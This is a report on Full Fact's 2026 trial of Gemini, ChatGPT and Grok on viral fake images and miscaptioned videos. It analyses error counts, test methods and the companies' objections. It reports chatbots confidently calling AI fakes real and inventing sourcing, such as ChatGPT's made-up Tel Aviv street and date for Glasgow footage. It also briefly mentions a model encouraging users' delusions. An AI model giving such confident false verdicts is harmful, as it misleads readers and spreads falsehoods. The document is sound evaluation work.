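# Full Fact's 2026 trial of AI chatbots on fake images and false claims

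## Full Fact, chatbots and how people use them to check claims

On 28 August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that AI chatbots had made 39 major errors when its staff asked them about false claims circulating online. The chatbots were Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The errors came from the first five months of a trial that began in February, and most of them concerned pictures and videos. Most of the chatbots treated an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. The picture drew on a true story about a passenger who nearly went out of the window.

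### The charity and its fact checks

Full Fact is a charity based in London that published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025. A fact check is an article that tests a specific public claim against evidence and gives a verdict. One staff member looks for claims in the morning's broadcast interviews with politicians, while others take turns searching newspapers, websites and social media (Full Fact, 2025). Staff also use the charity's own AI tools to search for repeats of claims it has already checked.

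This turns up far more than a small team can write about. Staff prioritise claims that have a wide audience or a prominent speaker, keep coming back, or could do harm, and they try to cover the whole political spectrum. They also consider whether a post is going viral and whether they can attach a correction to it on Facebook or Instagram through a Meta-funded programme. Full Fact's editor writes in *Why we fact check what we fact check* that the team also looks for signs, such as replies under a post, that a claim is misleading people. The claims in the trial came out of this process, so they are a selection of prominent, plausible falsehoods, and the error count is not an error rate for everything people ask chatbots.

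Full Fact's *How we fact check* sets out the charity's routine for checking a claim. The writer works out what the claim means, including any assumption behind it, and contacts whoever made it unless the source is obvious. The charity aims for at least two sources on the central point, links to primary material such as data tables and legal documents, and consults outside experts when it lacks the knowledge itself. A second researcher reviews every article before it goes online. Each article opens with a short summary of the claim and the conclusion, so a reader or a chatbot that finds the page can get the verdict from the first few lines.

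Full Fact's funding bears on the trial because Google was until recently one of its biggest backers. The charity's income in 2025 was £3,054,478, according to its *Funding* page. Individual donors gave £426,692 of that, including tax relief, and Meta paid £342,712 for work on its platforms. Google and its charitable arm provided about £360,000, but that support was ending. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google supplied more than £1 million of the charity's £2.9 million income in 2024, directly or through funds it supports. After the money stopped, Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce.

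This could give Full Fact a motive to judge Gemini harshly, or to be lenient, since the charity told Tobitt that it still hopes Google will come back. Neither OpenAI nor X appears among its donors of more than £25,000 in 2025. Full Fact also has a professional stake in the subject, having won a £400,000 grant to build a benchmark of chatbot accuracy. It says that funders have no input into editorial decisions. A more useful safeguard is its published list of errors, which names the model and the claim in each case so that outsiders can compare them with the relevant fact check.

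### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it can predict fairly well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. Further training steers those predictions towards useful replies. When someone asks a question, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far and predicts again until the reply is complete. This process doesn't check sentences against a store of verified facts, so a false answer can be just as fluent as a true one.

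The training text also ends at a certain date, called the training cut-off. A model trained on text up to the summer of 2025 has no information about a fire in March 2026. Companies get round this with retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The answer depends heavily on what the search finds. In the first hours after an event there may be little or nothing reliable to find, which is known as a data void, and the search may return the very posts that started the rumour. A published fact check should fill the gap, and Full Fact asked the chatbots its questions before and after publication to see whether it did.

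Chatbots do not always search the web before answering. *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's investigation for the consumer organisation Which?, noted that web search is often off by default in these tools. OpenAI told Which? that people researching consumer products should select ChatGPT's built-in search tool, which suggests that ChatGPT does not run a search for every question.

Many current models take images as well as text. The software converts a picture into numbers that the model processes alongside the words of the question, and the model can then describe a scene, read a shop sign or name a landmark. If a user pastes a link to a social media post instead, the model receives only the text of the link, unless the software around it opens the page and passes the image on.

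The same question can also get different answers in a chatbot's app and through its application programming interface (API), a channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. Most people use an app or a website, where the company has picked the model, written standing instructions for it and decided when it should search. Developers use an API, where they can choose an older or newer model and have to decide which extras, such as search, to switch on. Full Fact used APIs, and both Google and OpenAI objected that this was not how most people use their products.

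### Fake pictures and real pictures with false captions

An AI-generated image or video, such as the Ryanair window, is one that an AI tool has made from scratch. Some of these fakes contain visible mistakes. Full Fact identified one video as AI-made partly because it showed the St George's Cross incorrectly. Others carry a provenance signal, which is a watermark or attached record that shows how the file was made. Full Fact uses one such system, Google's SynthID, to help determine whether someone has manipulated an image.

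Miscaptioned footage is genuine material that someone presents as showing a different place, time or event. During the trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about a video of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia that people were sharing as a scene from Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack. Looking for glitches or using a watermark detector doesn't help here, because the footage is real. The checker has to trace an earlier copy of the video or match the buildings in it to a location. A chatbot could therefore be excellent at spotting AI images and still fail badly on miscaptioned ones. In another case that Full Fact checked, people shared both kinds together, claiming that AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport showed recent attacks on the airport in Riyadh.

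### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported, after reaching 900 million weekly users in late February. Earlier in the year, OpenAI said that use of search inside ChatGPT had nearly tripled in twelve months. Google says its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, reach 2.5 billion people a month. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites that figure to explain why chatbot accuracy matters to the public. The two totals measure different habits, because people choose to use ChatGPT but see AI Overviews whether or not they want them. The trial did not include AI Overviews, although Google builds them on the same family of models as its chatbot.

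Full Fact (2026) noted in its annual report on Britain's information environment that 54% of adults use AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24. Laughlin reported that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults Which? surveyed in September 2025 said they used AI to search the web. Around a third thought it already mattered more to them than standard web searching. About half of the AI users trusted the information they got to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users.

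A YouGov poll that Full Fact commissioned in March 2026 found much less enthusiasm for AI tools. Only 20% of UK adults trusted them to provide accurate and reliable information. The poll also asked what people would be most likely to do if they came across a political claim during an election campaign and were unsure whether it was true. Just 5% said they would use an AI tool, while 27% would go to a fact-checking website and 49% would search online.

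These results conflict less than they seem to. Which? asked about trust only among people who already use AI, and people tend to use what they trust, while YouGov asked everybody. YouGov's question about checking also covered only politics at election time, when people may be more careful than when they are wondering about a picture of a plane. The 5% probably understates how many people would end up with an AI answer, because many of the 49% who would search online will find an AI Overview at the top of the page.

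Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes it as very common for X users to reply to a doubtful post with "@grok is this true?". Grok answers in the same thread, so a wrong reply reaches everyone reading it, not just the person who asked. Few people feel able to judge such material themselves. In the YouGov poll, only 3% of adults found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated.

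### How much AI fakery there is, and how much of it does harm

Fact checkers now often encounter AI-made material. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those it published in October 2025. In the comment piece *What's the harm?* (2026), Full Fact's training manager, Joseph O'Leary, wrote that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

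That share describes the charity's workload, not the fraction of online content, or even of false content, that comes from AI. Full Fact gave a similar warning about its earlier monthly counts. Mark Frankel, the charity's head of public affairs, told Tobitt in June 2026 that after the job cuts it was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year before, so some of the rise in the share could come from changes in what the team had time to check. But the jump from four to 27 came before those cuts and is too large for them to explain.

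O'Leary's piece drew on a study of harm that Full Fact carried out with the University of Westminster. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the researchers collected 112 examples of AI-generated or AI-altered false information that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. These included videos, fabricated audio, doctored images and some false statements by chatbots, and people had seen them tens of millions of times in total. The researchers then used a harm-risk model from an earlier four-year project to assess whether each falsehood could plausibly lead to specific consequences, alone or by adding to the effect of similar claims.

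The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (84%) gave a substantially false or misleading picture, while the other 18 were inaccurate only in a narrow respect. They found a substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm in 46 items (41%), and little or no such potential in the remaining 66. The possible harms included street violence, abuse, financial scams and bad health decisions, as well as slower effects such as damage to people's dealings with the police or a greater readiness to believe conspiracy theories. Of the 58 possible outcomes, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it, and ten could affect a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims, trans people or police officers.

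The researchers judged potential harm and did not measure how many people acted on a fake. They also describe the 112 items as a snapshot, so the 41% should not be applied to AI fakes in general. Still, they judged well over half of the items to be close to harmless, which helps correct the idea that every AI fake is a threat.

Full Fact checks even harmless AI images. In a 2024 piece on why the charity checks what it does, its editor argued that AI images shared as real gradually wear away people's trust in what they see online, even when each one is trivial. The Westminster study counts this loss of trust as an effect separate from the specific harms and attributes it to all 94 substantially misleading items.

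## How the trial was run, what it counted and what the companies objected to

### Two rounds of questions

Full Fact started the trial in February 2026 and ran it as part of its normal fact-checking work. Shortly before an article went online, the reporter drafted a neutrally worded question about the claim, one a reader might reasonably ask a chatbot. Staff sent the question by API to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, then judged whether each answer was accurate. They asked the same question again after the article was published.

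Full Fact deliberately chose three Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to Google's latest generation at the time, and the two 2.5 models belonged to the previous one. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models and recommends its Pro models for complex tasks. Full Fact accessed ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a particular model, so nobody outside the companies can tell exactly which version produced the answers.

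The neutral wording matters because chatbots often agree with what a user seems to believe. A question such as "why is the airline hiding this photo?" implies that the photo is real.

The first round shows the answers a reader could have got from a chatbot while a claim was spreading and before Full Fact had published anything about it. It doesn't always capture a data void, because by the time a reporter has nearly finished an article, the material that settles the claim is often online, and other fact checkers or news sites may already have addressed it.

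Full Fact's staff judged the answers knowing what their own research had found. Most of the claims were simple to judge, such as whether a video showed Tel Aviv, but others left more room for opinion. One Gemini model correctly rejected a rumour about Prince William but added a false statement about the King, and Full Fact counted that as an error. The charity calls all 39 errors major without explaining how a major error differs from a minor one, and it doesn't mention a second person checking the judgements.

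Most of the claims in the trial were false, so a chatbot that called every picture a fake would have done well on the AI-generated ones. The miscaptioned videos partly correct for this because they use real footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was marked wrong for dismissing film of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

Full Fact also doesn't mention asking any question more than once within a round, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times each, with web search on and off. Depending on the set-up, the three answers disagreed on 6% to 21% of the questions. Some answers in the trial might therefore have changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on a second attempt.

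### The Ryanair window picture

On 10 July 2026 a cabin window came loose a few minutes into a flight from Thessaloniki in Greece to Memmingen in Germany. Fortune (2026) reported that the rush of air dragged a 61-year-old man partly outside before passengers pulled him back. The plane returned to Thessaloniki. Ryanair, whose subsidiary operated the flight, disputes accounts that the man's head and shoulder went through the window.

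Genuine photos and video of the damage exist, but a fake picture also spread widely on social media. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* compared it with the real ones. The fake shows a window with its whole frame destroyed and broken glass across the seats, but the genuine pictures show neither. The footwell and oxygen masks also look different. Full Fact then found an invisible SynthID watermark in the file, which indicated that someone had made the picture with OpenAI's tools.

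In the first round, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said the picture was real. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't appear in the entry for this claim. Full Fact lists only the mistakes, so the entry doesn't show whether they recognised the fake or gave a vague answer that staff didn't count as a major error.

The mistake is understandable, because a chatbot that searched for the incident would have found plenty of reliable reports about a broken window on a Ryanair flight, and all of them would have seemed to support the picture. Reports of the event can't show that a particular image of it is genuine. Establishing that requires comparing the image with the real photos or checking it for the watermark.

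ChatGPT accepted a picture made with its own developer's tools. A chatbot doesn't automatically have access to a record of every image those tools produce. OpenAI's check is a separate web page where a person uploads an image file, and OpenAI says it looks for both the watermark and the record attached to the file. The company had announced this public check in May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), but opened it to other software through an API only on 31 July, three weeks after the flight. A person who had saved the picture could therefore have checked it before developers could build the same check into their programs.

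Three models gave wrong answers about the Ryanair picture in the first round, but none did in the second, after Full Fact had published its article. The picture counts as only one of the 39 errors.

### What the 39 errors add up to

The published list has 33 entries for the first round and six for the second. Each entry covers one claim, however many models got it wrong. In the first round, 16 entries name one model, nine name two, six name three and two name four. If each model's mistake counts separately, the list contains 60 wrong answers from before publication and seven from afterwards.

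| Model | Wrong answers listed before publication | Wrong answers listed after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| All five | 60 | 7 |

These figures are a tally of the entries in the list, and Full Fact does not publish totals by model. All six second-round entries concern claims already in the first-round list, so the 39 errors come from 33 claims.

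The trial's error rate can't be calculated because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. If it tested 50 claims on all five models, the 60 wrong answers would be 24% of 250. If it tested 300 claims, they would be 4% of 1,500. Full Fact publishes hundreds of articles a year, so either number of claims is possible.

The table isn't a fair ranking either. Full Fact doesn't say whether every model received every question, or whether all of them had the same ability to search the web and open links. Grok gave more than twice as many wrong answers as any other model, so if all five received every question, it did worst on this set of claims, however many questions there were. A model that often declined to answer would also have few errors without being much use. The gaps between the other four models are small enough that asking the questions again might change their order.

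Google had three models in the trial and the other companies had one each, so comparing Gemini's combined 28 wrong answers with ChatGPT's nine would be misleading.

### The companies' replies and Full Fact's reason for using APIs

Full Fact asked the companies for comment. OpenAI replied that it took the examples seriously and that improving factual accuracy remained an important focus. It objected that testing through an API did not reproduce what a typical ChatGPT user gets, and that the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files themselves. OpenAI said this difference mattered for interpreting the results.

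A Google spokesperson said the trial had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" and did not represent how most people use AI. The company also said it had put the same claims to the Gemini website after Full Fact got in touch, and that they were "consistently debunked". Grok gave the most wrong answers, and X did not respond to a request for comment about it.

Full Fact couldn't tell which versions of the chatbots people were using in apps or online, so it used APIs to test a sample of Gemini models instead. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), which compared shopping advice from ChatGPT and Gemini, found that the ChatGPT website doesn't tell logged-out users which model has answered them. With an API, a tester can request a model by name and record it.

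That advantage applies to the three Gemini models, but much less to ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, because Full Fact didn't specify the exact model. The name "Grok 4" could cover versions that give very different answers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a statement that presented ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology, on a scale from 0 to 100. In November 2025, one version of Grok 4 accessed through the API gave it an average of 24, and a version called Grok 4 Fast gave it 70.

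A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their results for GPT-5 with those from a test through the same API channel about two months earlier. The earlier answers contained roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as helpful behaviour, but in the later answers helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a similar margin. Full Fact's trial lasted more than twice as long as the gap between those tests, so the models it tested may have changed during the trial without a change of name.

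### Whether the apps would have answered differently

Google and OpenAI are right that most people don't use an API. This weakens the trial's findings only to the extent that the apps would have answered differently, and several research groups have compared the apps' answers with the API's.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through the API and through their chat websites between March and May 2026, while Full Fact's trial was under way. The researchers took questions from nine standard test sets, asked each one five times and sent identical requests through both routes within seconds of each other. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and all seven systems in the study did better through the API.

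The researchers also tried to make the API behave more like the websites by adding approximate copies of the standing instructions that the companies give their chatbots. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the websites' but barely reduced the gap in accuracy, so Full Fact couldn't have solved the problem just by copying ChatGPT's instructions into its requests.

If the same pattern held for Full Fact's questions, the apps would have made slightly more mistakes than the API. But Wang and colleagues turned off web search for ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to use it because they couldn't turn it off on the website. Their questions also had settled answers and didn't involve viral pictures. Search matters much more for a question about a video from last week.

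Full Fact doesn't describe its search settings, but at least some of the models must have had web access, because Grok and Gemini cited its articles in the second round. The search-enabled half of the experiment by Encarnación and colleagues is therefore the more relevant one. With search on, the ChatGPT website answered 84.4% of a set of safety questions correctly, compared with 80.6% through the API. On a set of questions about social bias, the API was about two points ahead, which could be chance. Search lowered accuracy on both the website and the API.

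These results give OpenAI's objection some support, since the website did better than the API in one of the two tests with search on. They don't suggest that the website would have avoided most of the errors in the trial. The test questions were multiple choice, so a four-point difference on them can't be assumed to hold for fake pictures.

The clearest difference between apps and APIs is in the sources they use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to a chatbot's website, then sent it to the API within a fraction of a second of capturing the reply. On average, only 12.0% of the sites shown in either answer appeared in both for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini.

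Those figures look dramatic partly because a chatbot often picks new sources when someone repeats a question. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 50 health questions. Two answers shared about 39% of their sites when both came from ChatGPT or both came from the API, and about 30% when one came from each. Using ChatGPT rather than the API made a difference, but ordinary variation between answers accounted for more of the mismatch. The medical content differed less between ChatGPT and the API than the length, layout and sources did.

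The kind of source can change as well. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares citations in answers about mental health from several companies' products. It reports that government and public bodies made up 26.4% of ChatGPT's English citations but 70.6% of those from GPT-5.4 mini, a model available through OpenAI's API. The API model cited no news sources. Google's AI Overviews and the Gemini model in the comparison were much closer to each other.

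An API that favours official websites might do well on a medical question but badly on a picture no government has commented on. So someone using the ChatGPT or Gemini app could well have seen different sources, and sometimes a different verdict, from those Full Fact recorded. The studies don't show that the app would usually have been right where the API was wrong.

In tests on more contested subjects, the differences between the website and the API go in both directions. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 behaved slightly more harmfully on the ChatGPT website than through the API, whereas the older GPT-4o had behaved much worse through the API. In February 2026 Scarso and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro gave the nationalist statement 15 out of 100 through the API and nearly 36 on the website. One version of Grok 4 also rated it about nine points higher on the website. Grok 4.1 Fast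 gave it 75 through the API but scattered scores, mostly zeros, on the website, which the researchers interpreted as a breakdown rather than a considered judgement.

More direct evidence shows that consumer products make the same kinds of mistake. In the trial, Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as footage from Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) records Grok making the same error in public replies on X, where it also insisted that a real photo of the fire was AI-generated. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, also reported the Glasgow mistake and noted that X's moderation system had attached a warning to the video.

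Google's consumer products have made similar errors, though this example comes from its picture-search tool, Google Lens, and not the Gemini app. After an attack on a train at Huntingdon in November 2025, the AI Overview in Lens described an AI-generated image of an injured man as a still from a BBC report. Grok told users that the same image appeared to be a genuine photo, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025).

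The API objection therefore limits what the trial can show about how often app users get wrong answers, but it is a weak reason to dismiss the errors. It is weakest for Grok, because Full Fact and RTÉ saw one of the trial's errors happen on X.

### Links instead of pictures

OpenAI's complaint about links is more serious, because most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. If the software around a model fails to open the link, the model receives only the wording of the question and any search results, so it can't detect visual flaws such as a melted hand or a wrong oxygen mask.

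Some answers in the list suggest this may have happened. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". Models can misread a picture that badly, but it seems at least as likely that these two guessed without seeing it. Full Fact doesn't report which links the models managed to open.

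The trial is therefore poor evidence about how well these models recognise AI-generated images. To measure that, a tester would need to give the same model both the link and the file and compare the answers. The tester could also check the file for a watermark, and on the Ryanair picture that check would have settled whether the image was AI-generated. ChatGPT might not have run the check itself, since OpenAI sends users to a separate page for it.

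The objection does much less to excuse the answers. If a chatbot can't open a post, the useful reply is that it can't see the picture, but in the Ryanair case three models answered that the picture was real. A reader can't tell whether that verdict was based on the image or on news reports about the flight.

Sharing a link is also a natural way to ask about a post. Someone who sees a doubtful post on a phone can copy its link or take a screenshot, and neither Full Fact nor OpenAI gives figures for which people do more often. On X, users can tag Grok under the post instead.

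### Older models and Google's retest

Google's point about out-of-date models is partly right. The two Gemini 2.5 models produced 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers in the first round, and Full Fact quoted Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark". Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than either older model, but it still made seven, and it was the only Gemini model with more than one error in the second round.

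Removing the older models would also make little difference to the number of entries. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, 30 of the 33 first-round entries would remain, because at least one other model got those claims wrong. Without any Gemini model, 27 would remain. Google's objection is a reason not to judge its current products by the Gemini totals, but it doesn't explain most of the list.

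OpenAI could have made the same complaint about the model's age. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Pu and colleagues noted that by April 2026 the default model for everyone with a ChatGPT account was GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, roughly halfway through the five months. If Full Fact's requests reached the original GPT-5, Full Fact was testing a model that most ChatGPT users no longer used. However, businesses that build their own chatbots through an API may keep using older models after the app has switched to a newer one.

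Google's retest is harder to assess. Google didn't say in its statement which model answered, how many times it asked each question, or whether it used links or uploaded files. It ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, so it could have fixed particular answers first, though there is no evidence that it did. When Full Fact reported mistakes by Google Lens in 2025, Google said it uses such examples to improve (Full Fact, *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*).

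Even without any fixes, the retest should have gone better than the first round, because the Gemini website could find Full Fact's articles on the claims if they were already online. In the trial itself, the number of wrong Gemini answers in the list fell from 28 before publication to four afterwards, with the same models and the same API. Google didn't need a newer model or a better app to get most of that improvement.

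Chance would also have turned some failures into correct answers, because Google retested claims that Gemini had already got wrong and answers vary from one attempt to the next. For a fair comparison, Google would have had to retest the claims that its models got right as well, since some of those answers could have changed for the worse.

The retest is still some evidence in Google's favour. A Gemini model still failed on three claims after Full Fact had published its articles, and if "consistently debunked" covers those three, the website did better on them than the API had. But the retest can't show what Gemini users would have read in the hours when the claims were first spreading.

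Both companies have since moved their users to newer models. In early September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the Gemini website listed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as its default. When they asked the logged-out version of ChatGPT which model it was, it answered GPT-5.6 Luna, though they couldn't confirm this. Full Fact tested neither model. Repeating the old questions with search switched on wouldn't recreate the first round, because the newer models could now find the fact checks, so a fair test would need new claims.

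## Errors about images and video

Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries in Full Fact's first-round list and 54 of its 60 wrong answers. Every first-round mistake listed for ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro involved a picture or video. Full Fact doesn't sort its list by type of error, but the 27 entries can be divided into four groups based on its descriptions.

| What went wrong | Entries | Grok 4 | ChatGPT 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
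|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or edited material taken as real | 14 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Genuine footage given the wrong place, time or event | 10 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fiction taken as news | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine footage called AI-generated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All visual errors | 27 | 20 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Two of the 28 wrong answers in the top row only loosely fit that row's category. One described a fake picture of a rally in Wigan as the back of a bus, and the other described it as a car boot sale.

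Grok's high total comes mainly from fakes. It accepted 13 of the 14, and the only one it isn't listed as accepting is an image of the Earth seen from a moon crater. Grok accepted all five AI-generated videos among the fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the only other mistake on those videos. On genuine footage with a false caption, Grok made seven errors, only one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Fakes about real events

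Early on 23 March 2026, an arson attack in Golders Green, north London, damaged four ambulances belonging to Hatzola Northwest, a Jewish ambulance service. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jewish charity ambulances set on fire* (2026) reports that police were investigating a suspected antisemitic hate crime. A picture of burning ambulances then spread on social media, and Grok identified it as the real scene. Full Fact compared the picture with genuine photos and found that it showed three ambulances instead of four, in the wrong positions and in front of the wrong buildings. A reverse image search, which uses a picture instead of words as the search query, also labelled the file as made with Google AI because it carried a SynthID watermark.

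Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both treated a fake photo of a funeral in Iran as real. Iranian authorities said that 168 people died in a strike on a school on 28 February, and satellite images show burn marks around a school in the city of Minab. The picture, which the MP Zarah Sultana shared, appeared to show parents leaning over the children's bodies. Full Fact consulted Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, who concluded that AI had generated the picture. Several shrouds carried the same portrait, other portraits were featureless smears, and the number of portraits on each body increased towards the back of the scene.

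The picture could also be identified as fake more easily from its source, because the account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found had described it as an AI-generated photo, shared "symbolically". Malashenko (2026) also relied on visible AI flaws and an admission by the source account in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, a check for the American site Lead Stories.

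A picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant should have been even easier to identify as fake for any model that received the file. Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* points out the visible watermark of Google's Gemini, a diamond in the bottom right corner. Google's detector also found an invisible SynthID watermark. The building appeared to be the Bushehr nuclear plant, but its chimney was closer to the sea than its dome, the opposite of what satellite images show. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all called the picture real. Gemini did so despite the two Google watermarks, much as ChatGPT had accepted the Ryanair picture.

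These fakes all drew on real or reported events: an arson attack, a strike on a school, and the human chains that Iranians reportedly formed around bridges and power plants. As with the Ryanair window, news coverage of the event could seem to confirm the picture. The same was true of an AI-generated image of the Earth that fooled four models and that people attributed to the Artemis II moon mission.

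Other fakes on the list showed scenes not tied to any particular event, such as a woman in a niqab being told to leave a Tesco, or a small boat crossing the Channel. The clip in Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* shows someone complaining about immigration and the price of energy and food. It appeared on 21 May, a few days after a large march in London. A text search is unlikely to expose a video like this, because it doesn't identify a person or protest that news reports could contradict. The checker has to examine the video itself or find out who posted it first.

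### Real footage in the wrong place

On 8 March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. RTÉ reported that a Turkish-language account on X shared video of the fire that day, claiming it showed firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When Full Fact asked about the clip, Grok gave the Tel Aviv story too. ChatGPT gave an answer that looked much better researched, saying that the video matched footage of a residential building on fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, first posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the clip to October 2024.

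Full Fact doesn't say whether N12 ever posted such a video, but the match was false either way because the Glasgow building didn't burn until 16 months later. The two models gave the same wrong month and may have found the same misleading page, but the published extracts are too short to show this. ChatGPT's answer is the more troubling of the two because it included an outlet, a date and a street name, which a careful reader would take as signs of proper checking.

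Full Fact settled the question by matching the clip to a video posted by Vyro Media, which the BBC had also used. Grok had told users on X that a separate photo of the fire was AI-generated. Full Fact traced that photo to a street near the station and matched its details to other images from the scene.

Besides treating the fake funeral as real, Grok misidentified genuine footage and photos from Minab, which could have led users to dismiss them. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) records Grok telling users that footage of the school strike showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that photos of freshly dug graves came from Jakarta, though it gave other users a different explanation for the same photos. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chandra (2026) found that Grok gave three conflicting accounts of one video of the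 attack.

In most of the ten entries about miscaptioned material, the wrong answer seems to repeat the claim already circulating. Grok accepted that a traffic jam in Armenia consisted of people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash both accepted that Spanish football fans were Albanians protesting against a land sale.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to give a wrong explanation of its own. It mistook the Armenian traffic jam for the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023, a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for the Handforth Parish Council meeting that went viral in 2020, and a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a farmers' protest. It did place the procession in the right country, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro placed it in Southampton. These answers might have stopped a reader from believing the original post, but they would also have given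 the reader a new false story to pass on.

Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash both mistook a Bengali-language video by a Green Party candidate for an election victory speech. The candidate, who lost the race for mayor of Newham in east London, said it was a campaign message from weeks earlier asking people to vote, according to a Full Fact round-up republished by Newswav. The clip had gone viral after a television programme showed it while results were coming in. A model that received the audio and understood Bengali could have recognised that it was not a victory speech without identifying the place or the date.

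### The march that four models dated wrongly

ChatGPT and all three Gemini models misdated a video of a march in London. Unite the Kingdom, a movement associated with the activist Tommy Robinson, held marches on 13 September 2025 and 16 May 2026. People were sharing a video of the first march as if it showed the second, and when Full Fact asked about it, all four models gave the later date. Full Fact doesn't list Grok for this claim.

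Full Fact checked two old clips that were circulating with this caption and doesn't say which one it used in the trial. The first shows a crowd crossing Westminster Bridge. Full Fact's *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026) explains that the May march stayed north of the Thames, while the September one began south of the river and crossed the bridge. The charity also found the clip in posts from September 2025. Full Fact (2026) dated the second clip, an aerial video with a Guardian watermark, to September as well. Some commenters suspected it was AI-generated, but the footage was real.

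The models got the organisers and the city right, but not the date. Both marches filled central London with similar-looking crowds, so the date can't be determined from the scene's appearance alone. To date the bridge clip, a model would have needed to compare the location with the two routes or find the earlier upload. The mistake makes the second march look bigger than it was. The Metropolitan Police estimated that about 60,000 people attended in May, compared with 110,000 to 150,000 in September.

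Grok had made the opposite mistake after the September march, when it told users that a genuine video of the crowd, posted by the police, came from a 2020 anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) placed the scene at the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue and confirmed the September date.

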